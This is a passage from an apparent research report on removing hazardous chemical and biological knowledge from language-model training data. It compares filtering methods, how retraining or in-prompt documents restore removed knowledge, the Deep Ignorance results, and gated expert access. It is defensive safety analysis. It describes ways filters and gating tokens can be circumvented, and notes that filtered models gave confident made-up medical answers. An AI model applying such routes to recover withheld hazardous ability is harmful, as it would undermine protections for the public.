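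About 77% of documents contained at least one token labeled as medical. A separate document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so removing the documents whole would discard as much non-medical text as medical text. In models with 521 million parameters trained on corpora filtered to different degrees, token filtering reduced biology performance less than document filtering did for the same reduction in medical performance.

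The team then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the damage as a loss of compute efficiency:

slowdown = compute used on the filtered corpus / compute an unfiltered model would need for the same loss on medical text

For the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Compute depends on the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and the team increased both together, so a 7,000-fold difference in compute is roughly an 84-fold difference in size. On medical text, the model trained with token removal was about as good as an ordinary one with 22 million parameters, and the document-filtered model was about as good as an ordinary one with 330 million. The 22 million figure seems to rely on extending the trend, since it is smaller than any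 model in the series.

Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when viral proteins were removed from the training data of models that learn protein sequences. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins than the filtered ones did, which widened the gap between them. The filter Anthropic used may therefore have a greater effect on a larger model than the one-third reduction Anthropic found.

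On two medical exams, Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored close to chance, with no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine. Their written answers were more worrying: when asked how to tell a cold from Covid, filtered models discussed how low the temperature has to fall for a cold to occur. Even the token-filtered models, which were trained without most of the medical text, produced fluent nonsense rather than "I don't know." If a chemistry filter had the same effect, a parent asking about fumes in the kitchen could get a confident but made-up answer.

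Training the model to refuse could help. After the team trained the largest models to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. However, models trained on token-filtered text were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another. If a chemistry filter removed both poisoning first aid and dangerous procedures, the model might not be able to refuse questions about the procedures while still answering those about first aid.

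Filtering also has to start early. Masking tokens was about ten times less effective when the team began it 40% of the way through pretraining. A developer who cleans only the text for midtraining or fine-tuning will therefore lose much of the benefit. Label errors also weakened the filter considerably, even when only a small number of labels were randomly flipped. The team could make up for a poor classifier by setting a very low threshold and training a larger model, but more aggressive filtering made the models worse at everything.

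### Retraining a filtered model

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can try to teach it the missing subject. Rathi and Radford measured how much training this takes by fine-tuning their models on medical papers and counting the tokens needed to match an unfiltered model's loss. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal representations of a subject. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing masking took 3 times as many, and undoing token removal took 13 times as many.

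*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) ran a similar comparison and found a smaller advantage for token removal. It also tested a way of using the removed documents, in which every 50 ordinary training steps are followed by one step in the opposite direction on medical text, which raises the model's loss on that text. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one.

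| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Documents removed | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Documents removed, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Tokens removed | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Documents removed, with opposing steps | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

At the larger size, token removal took 2.16 times as much retraining to undo as document removal. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, the ratio was almost 9. The two teams used different model sizes, filtering rates and training algorithms, any of which could explain the gap. Both found that token removal is harder to reverse than document removal, and that the difference grows with model size.

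The 230,000 tokens are roughly the length of two novels, and the model had trained on about 20 billion. Even the opposing steps raised the requirement only to about 0.01% of the pretraining text. These amounts restore the model's ability to predict medical papers, which is a looser standard than giving correct medical advice. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests of medical knowledge, the model trained with opposing steps still scored lower than the document-filtered one at the end of the retraining.

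### No test of chemistry alone

No public study seems to have filtered chemistry by itself. Chen and colleagues targeted all four kinds of CBRN weapon at once and reported a single score. Other studies filtered medicine, viral proteins or information related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an alternative in which text on each hazardous subject trains only a removable set of neurons reserved for that subject. Its four subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question how filtering's effectiveness differs between kinds of harm.

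An average over several subjects can hide large differences. In Maiwald and colleagues' largest model, one virus family accounted for about 77% of the damage to its predictions of viral proteins. Similarly, Anthropic's 2.9-point drop could have come mostly from biology, with hardly any change in chemistry, or the reverse.

A test of chemistry alone would also need more questions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives margins of error of more than 4 points either way on WMDP's 408 chemistry questions. An 80% chance of detecting a 2.9-point drop between two models would require about 4,000 questions per model if each model answered a separate set. Giving both models the same questions reduces that number, but 408 would probably still be too few.

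Medicine is also an imperfect stand-in for hazardous chemistry because medical text is much more common. Suppose a fifth of the tokens in a corpus belong to the target and a classifier has 90% precision and recall. It wrongly flags about 2.5% of the other tokens, which is acceptable. If the target made up only 0.01% of the corpus, as in the billion-document example, a classifier with the same error rates would remove about 280 harmless tokens for every hazardous one. Hazardous chemistry is much closer to the second case. The medical experiments show that filtering can work with a good enough classifier, but not whether anyone can build one for a target this rare.

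Hazardous chemistry may also be hard to separate from general chemistry. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, while keeping the model's general coding skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on the company's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Hacking builds on ordinary programming much as dangerous synthesis builds on ordinary laboratory chemistry. If the comparison holds, a narrow chemistry filter would remove some of a large model's hazardous ability but leave most of it. Anthropic acknowledges that some hazardous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

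### A thread that mixes safety advice with a procedure

A 1,000-word thread on a hobbyist forum might open with a dangerous procedure of 250 words. One reply might explain what the fumes do and how to treat someone who has inhaled them. Another might correct, in everyday words, the mistake that spoiled the first attempt. Nobody has tested filters on threads like this, so we can only infer the likely results from how each method works.

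Filtering by the density of listed substance names could remove the wrong text. For example, if a 1,000-word thread describing a hazardous procedure mentions listed substances five times, their density is 0.5%. A 40-word post that mentions two listed substances to warn people never to combine them has a density of 5%. With a threshold of 1%, the filter would delete the warning and keep the procedure.

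A document classifier must score a forum thread as a unit, even when the thread mixes a hazardous procedure with first-aid advice and harmless conversation. If it removes the thread, the first-aid advice is lost too. If harmless conversation makes up three-quarters of the thread and pulls the score below the threshold, the whole procedure stays in the training data. A developer could split threads into separate posts before scoring them, which would keep the first-aid reply with little extra work. But a reply that corrects a mistake in the procedure using everyday language would then look harmless on its own.

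Token filtering would probably hide the opening post, which contains the procedure, and keep the first-aid advice. Because the classifier reads the surrounding words, it is more likely than a filter that scores posts one by one to catch the reply that corrects the procedure in everyday language. If it misses that reply and the opening post is only masked, the model still reads the procedure while learning to predict the correction, so it may learn how the two fit together. If the post is removed instead, the model learns the correction without seeing the procedure.

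A filter can't remove the hazardous information from a warning against mixing two cleaners and keep the safety advice, because the same words convey both. If the filter hides the cleaners' names, the model learns only that mixing some cleaners is dangerous, which is little use to someone about to mix two particular ones. Developers will usually do better to keep warnings about household hazards like this one, since far more people could have the accident than would want to cause it.

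Topic classifiers are also limited because a passage's subject is a poor guide to how much it teaches. The software library *Bergson* (2026) supports data attribution, which estimates how much each training token contributed to a model's score on a chosen test. Its developers applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on biosecurity text. Filtering out the tokens that attribution picked raised the model's loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for tokens removed at random. In the thread, attribution might catch the plainly worded correction, but only if the test measures troubleshooting, which WMDP hardly does.

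The last option is to keep the whole thread and control when the model uses it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that marks hazardous passages with a special token instead of deleting them. The model learns to produce the hazardous content when the token is present and to refuse when it is absent. The company's server adds the token for approved uses, and a user who pastes it into a question gets a refusal. This would preserve the first aid, the warning and the chemistry around them. It suits a model that people can reach only through the company's servers, because someone who downloads an open-weight model could add the token themselves.

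## Whether removed knowledge comes back, and when removal is worth its cost

Filtering only helps while the model lacks the removed knowledge. A user can supply that knowledge by retraining the model on the missing subject or by putting a hazardous document in the prompt. Researchers have tried both on models whose training data was filtered for biology. The models relearned the subject slowly, but they used a document in the prompt almost as well as an unfiltered model did.

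### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its corpus

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) is the most detailed public account of filtering hazardous knowledge out of training data. Researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the University of Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the original corpus and the others on filtered versions. The filters targeted knowledge related to biological weapons, which the team measured with WMDP's biology questions.

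The filter starts with a list of keywords. The team took 15,231 papers that experts had marked as close to weapons work, and a language model extracted scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. After a second check and a comparison with general biology papers, 6,178 terms remained. A document with at least two of these terms goes to a classifier trained on 198,184 labelled examples, which decides whether to remove it. About nine documents in ten have too few listed terms to reach the classifier, so the whole process added less than 1% to the training computation.

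For the two main filtered models, however, the team filtered most of the corpus with the keyword list alone. From the first 500 billion tokens, it removed every flagged document, about 35 million of 410 million (8.42%). The two models differ only in the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more scientific text. The "strong" filter again used only the keyword list and removed 9.36% of these documents, while the "weak" filter also used the classifier to keep some of the flagged documents and removed 4.96%.

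| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, no options shown | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Weak | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |
| Strong | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |

Guessing would score 25% in every column. The team rebuilt the biology tests because WMDP's answer options can reveal the correct answer. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the original questions, more than either filtered model scored. Three other language models saw only the options, and all three still answered the same 405 questions correctly. The team dropped those questions, which left 868 for the multiple-choice test. In the test without options, the model rates the probability of each answer separately, so it cannot compare them.

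After correcting for guessing, the weakly filtered model kept (33.99 − 25) / (42.97 − 25), or 50%, of the unfiltered model's score on the multiple-choice test, but only 16% on the test without options. According to EleutherAI's post on *Deep Ignorance*, the best filters bring the model close to random chance, which fits the test without options much better than the multiple-choice test. The filtered model may still know enough general biology to eliminate some wrong options.

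General knowledge hardly declined. The team also trained a version in which the classifier reviewed flagged documents throughout the corpus. That version scored 35.25% and 25.74% on the two biology tests, so this second review seems to weaken protection only slightly.

### Retraining the filtered models

To test whether the knowledge would come back, researchers trained the filtered models further on up to 305 million tokens of biology papers, in 10,000 steps. This was a demanding test because the questions came from papers of the same kind. The filtered models improved but stayed noticeably behind the unfiltered one. A defence added to a finished model failed much sooner. UK AISI reports that filtering can resist retraining more than ten times as well as defences added after training.

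The 305 million tokens of text are only about 0.06% of what each model had read in pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues cite this amount as enough to restore the lost performance, although *Deep Ignorance* reports that a gap remained. Glarou and Jaggi needed far less text for their filtered medical models, but those models were smaller and only had to predict medical papers, which probably takes less relearning than answering test questions.

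Further training on ordinary text, in this case Wikipedia articles, left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged but quickly undid the defence added after training. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore hazardous knowledge by accident, at least if the documents are unrelated to the filtered subject.

The team also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two false versions of the hazardous papers, one with errors a layperson would miss and one with obvious nonsense. Adding these to the training data did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The team suspects that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to use clues in the questions. Even if this method worked, it would be a bad idea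 for chemistry, because a model that learned wrong hazard information could repeat it to someone asking about a spill.

### Giving a filtered model the missing text

*Deep Ignorance* tested models on 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers, asking each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given it.

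Circuit breaking, which failed under retraining, did better when the team supplied the abstracts. It trains a finished model so that hazardous subjects disrupt its internal activity, which stopped the models from using them. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore complement each other, but no combination worked when the team both retrained a model and supplied the text.

In 2025 the team played down the risk from text supplied to a model, arguing that a person with a search tool could read the same pages without one. O'Brien, who led the filtering work, now considers that argument a mistake because it relied too heavily on the chatbots of summer 2025 (*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, 2026). O'Brien can write code without help but still benefits greatly from AI agents that run experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, a person who has found a hazardous page might gain a lot from a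 model that explains it and plans around it.

O'Brien now calls filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models and worries that the paper was too optimistic about it. The paper had already reported that filtering is weak when hazardous text is supplied to the model, so O'Brien's view of what models can do with a document has changed more than the evidence has.

### Forum and wiki pages that the filter caught

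*Deep Ignorance* is unusual in describing what it removed by source. The last 50 billion training tokens included 3.7 billion from Wikipedia and 1.4 billion from Stack Exchange. Most of the removed documents were research papers or general web pages. When the team read a small random sample of removed documents from each source, most of the Stack Exchange threads looked harmless, including one about how to prevent reverse-engineering of a commercial program. The Wikipedia pages removed by mistake were often non-technical pages that mention a pandemic, such as an article about a college basketball tournament canceled because of COVID-19.

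The keyword list and the classifier usually gave the same result for papers but often differed on Stack Exchange, where the list flagged many threads that the classifier did not. Some of the classifier's remaining mistakes may come from its training data. Its labelled examples were mainly papers, and the team added variety by having a language model rewrite them as articles, lectures and exams, but not as forum threads. The team also set a very low threshold, removing any document that the classifier gave more than about a 1% chance of being hazardous.

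A developer building a chemistry filter could improve it with little extra work by adding both harmless and hazardous forum threads to the labelled examples. Without them, the filter would probably discard harmless threads and might miss dangerous ones written in everyday language.

### What the biology result implies for chemistry

The *Deep Ignorance* filter would probably do little about hazardous chemistry. Its classifier was trained with chemistry text as an example of harmless material, which made sense for a biology filter. A developer would need a new keyword list and new labelled documents, chosen by chemists.

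A keyword list would probably also work less well for chemistry, because so much of chemistry's vocabulary appears in everyday text. Many terms on the biology list are the names of particular viruses or specialised laboratory techniques, which seldom appear on ordinary pages. But the list included words as general as "bioinformatics", and in the team's tests only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were on target, in a test set where more than a third of all documents were.

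Another difference is how widely the knowledge is spread. The team suggests that filtering works well for precise scientific knowledge because it comes from a small subset of documents. This probably holds for the rarer details of chemical weapons, but it is much less true of common poisons and dangerous household mixtures, which appear in warnings, news reports and crime novels.

Removing hazardous pages may not be enough. Anthropic researchers found in January 2026 that training on ordinary chemistry text can increase a model's hazardous abilities. The biology experiments provide some evidence that documents unrelated to the filtered subject are less of a concern, but no such evidence for closely related ones.

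### The protein models

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at UK AISI, ran a harder test of durability on their protein models in October 2026. Each model had trained on about 315 billion tokens, with viral proteins either included or filtered out. Filtering raised the mid-sized model's loss on viral proteins by up to 0.44, but changed the models' loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008.

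At every model size, the lost ability came back within 1.4 billion tokens of training on the withheld sequences. That is 0.44% of the pretraining text, about eight times the share used in *Deep Ignorance*. The two results are compatible, since a model could still be behind after 0.06% and catch up by 0.44%. The comparison is rough because the subjects are so different, but it suggests that "resistant" in *Deep Ignorance* means slow to recover rather than unable to recover.

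Larger protein models needed more text to recover, because they had more to regain. This is encouraging for filters on frontier models, which are far larger than any model in these studies. But the share of pretraining text needed for recovery did not grow with model size in Rathi and Radford's language models, whereas it did in the protein models. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance.

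The study found that a narrow filter achieved much of the effect of a broad one. Removing all viral proteins and similar sequences cut 4.8% of the corpus, 42 times as much as removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans, but it damaged the mid-sized model's viral predictions only 1.6 times as much. The models also learned little about one virus family from the others.

Removing pages about a few dangerous substances may leave more of the relevant knowledge behind than removing a virus family does. Unrelated compounds often undergo the same reaction, so a model can learn something about one from a page about the other.

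Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also have to control who can get the models, or the data needed to retrain them. Controlling the data would be difficult in chemistry because libraries have held the relevant books and papers for decades, and developers cannot delete copies of forum threads on other sites.

### Wei and O'Brien on filtering for frontier models

Early in 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided against relying on filtering training data to guard against chemical and biological weapons. Wei accepted that keeping the knowledge out of a model was attractive, since the protection would still hold if a user tricked the model or a thief stole its weights. But Anthropic had found that removing only text directly about these weapons had a relatively small effect on what its models could do.

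Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought more research might improve it, but that it would probably require removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry, making the models much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic prefers classifiers that check conversations as they happen, because it can update them when someone finds a way around them.

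O'Brien welcomed the account but asked for the evidence behind it. Wei had not said how much hazardous ability fell relative to ordinary scientific ability, or how carefully Anthropic had built the filter. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on nearby subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, doing so prevented most of the loss of ability in ordinary biology. O'Brien also asked whether the tests resembled exams or practical tasks, and whether Anthropic had run all the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

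These are fair questions, and the one about replacement text matters especially for chemistry, because random web text would restore little of it. In Anthropic's published 2025 experiment, above-chance scores on hazardous material fell by a third without a significant loss of ordinary science, so Wei's more pessimistic account needs an explanation. The drop may have been real but too small to keep a much stronger model below Anthropic's safety thresholds.

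Wei and O'Brien also consider different products. Wei focused on models that people reach through Anthropic's servers, where the company can watch for misuse. Someone who believes that live classifiers work well will see little reason to lose useful chemistry knowledge through filtering. Open-weight models have no such classifiers once users download them, so O'Brien sees filtering as one of the few protections that can remain.

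A reader of O'Brien's page raised a different objection, that a capable model could work out hazardous knowledge from general principles, and that preventing this would require removing so much science that the model becomes useless. The objection is stronger for chemical principles than for practical details. A model can work out a compound's systematic name, but it can't deduce which step usually goes wrong in a particular procedure without being told. Removing troubleshooting advice might therefore do more good than removing explanations of how dangerous substances work.

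An experiment could settle much of this by training models on corpora with narrow, medium and broad chemistry filters, replacing the removed text with harmless chemistry. Each *Deep Ignorance* model took about five days to train on 128 processors, which a large company could easily afford. The experiment would need to test practical ability as well as multiple-choice knowledge, since Wei's doubts concern agents that can search and use tools.

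### What developers do in practice

*Deep Ignorance* lists Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 among several company documents that mention filtering. Whatever filtering it did, Anthropic still could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use CBRN weapons, so it released the model under stricter protections.

Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI and co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that companies avoid discussing their pretraining data because of competition and copyright risk. As a result, users of open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss have little basis for judging how much chemistry a filter removed.

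The clearest recent measurements come from Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, though they concern hacking rather than chemistry. According to The Next Web, its predecessor scored 33% on Moonshot's hacking test, so removing cyberattack text reduced a 57.5-point improvement by only 9.5 points, about a sixth. The comparison is rough because the new model is also better at programming overall. O'Brien calls the results weak and criticizes headlines that presented them as a curb on hacking.

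Filtering training data is a secondary defence for the largest models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that 95% of the frontier language models it examined had safeguards, which rely heavily on filtering at the time of use. Only 1.4% of the specialised biological models had any safeguards, though those that did were more likely to use filtered training data. Epoch AI does not give equivalent figures for chemistry models.

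### Restricted models for vetted users

O'Brien proposes making two models to avoid choosing between safety and science. The developer would pretrain one model on filtered data, then copy it after midtraining. More than 99% of users would get a general version with limited knowledge of hazardous subjects. O'Brien guesses that it might be useful up to the first year of a doctorate. The developer would train the other copy further on the removed text, and only people who had registered in advance, such as professional biologists, could use it.

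A registration scheme suits chemistry better than it may sound, because most people who ask chemistry questions don't need the material that a careful filter would remove. A student needs to know why two cleaners react, while a toxicologist may need much more. But many legitimate users fall in between, such as pest controllers, firefighters and teachers at small schools. The scheme would have to decide which of them to admit, and refusing too many would push them towards models with no restrictions.

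If little text was removed, the restricted copy could also overfit when trained on it, as Baek and colleagues saw with small collections. The developer would probably have to mix the hazardous text with other chemistry text.

A cheaper alternative is to keep one filtered model and give approved users a private collection of documents that it can search. *Deep Ignorance* suggests this because a filtered model can still use text in its prompt, which is an advantage when the company controls that text. This approach would need no second round of training, and the company could correct or withdraw a document at any time. However, the search could miss the right page when a compound has several names, and the model might misunderstand documents on a subject its training barely covered.

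A third approach is to confine hazardous knowledge to removable neurons, as in Anthropic's off-switch method. Maiwald and colleagues point out that one training run then yields both a restricted model for experts and a general model. All three approaches depend on the company keeping control of the version or the documents meant for experts. The restriction would fail if the restricted model's weights were released or stolen.

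Some models may have no users who need the hazardous material. At an October 2026 hearing quoted on O'Brien's page, the British MP Sarah Edwards asked UK AISI why a model for the public sector has to learn everything in the world. A school chemistry tutor, for example, could do without a great deal of that knowledge.

### Choosing what to do with each source

Removal is worth most when the filter catches the hazardous text and the person seeking it has no other way to get it into the model. As a rough guide,

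share of misuse prevented = r × (1 − s)

where r is the share of hazardous text that the filter removes and s is the share of would-be misusers who could supply or restore the missing text. If r is 95% and s is 80%, filtering prevents 19% of misuse. If only 30% could get round it, the figure is about 67%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured s for chemistry. It is probably high for a model that can search the web, unless the developer also monitors what the model reads.

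The developer has to weigh the benefit of removing knowledge against the answers the model loses. Warnings about household hazards are worth keeping. Removing detailed procedures for causing harm is easier to justify because ordinary users lose little, even if removal stops only some of the people who would misuse the procedures.

The choice also depends on how the model will be deployed. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep more borderline chemistry in the corpus and rely on live checks. A developer releasing open weights can't remove what the model learned from copies people have already downloaded, so it makes sense to filter borderline procedures more strictly and supply them through retrieval tools that someone else can monitor.

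The table applies this to the main kinds of source. "E" marks a cell that is based on an experiment, though often one that used an older model or a mixture of sources, and "J" marks a judgement. Every choice in the last column is a judgement, because no study has compared these options for chemistry.

| Source | Likely gain in accuracy | Hazard | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and lecture notes | Small on basic questions; reading them added 3 points to an older model's score (E) | Low; mostly principles (J) | Keep (J) |
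| Encyclopedia pages | Close to none if the general corpus has them; further training on Wikipedia barely helped T5 (E) | Low; useful warnings outweigh the detail (J) | Keep, and don't add extra copies (J) |
| Question-and-answer sites | Unmeasured; probably small, and largest for troubleshooting (J) | Low to moderate, depending on moderation (J) | Keep, with corrections attached; filter post by post (J) |
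| Hobbyist boards | Unmeasured; possibly useful for rare practical problems (J) | Highest; practical detail without expert review (J) | Filter strictly, or leave out if nobody can check the filter (J) |
| Research papers | Mixed; reading them lowered an older model's score on basic questions (E) | Moderate; papers made up most of what a biology filter removed (E) | Keep most, and restrict the flagged ones to vetted users (J) |
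| Patents | Large on reaction tasks when the model could read them (E) | Moderate; many procedures, little explanation (J) | Leave to retrieval, with screening (J) |
| Safety data sheets | Uncertain; safety documents in the prompt made most tested models less accurate (E) | Low (J) | Keep some, and retrieve the sheet for a named product (J) |
| Compound databases | Little from names and formulas on the tests tried (E); more likely for exact values (J) | Low without procedures (J) | Leave to retrieval (J) |
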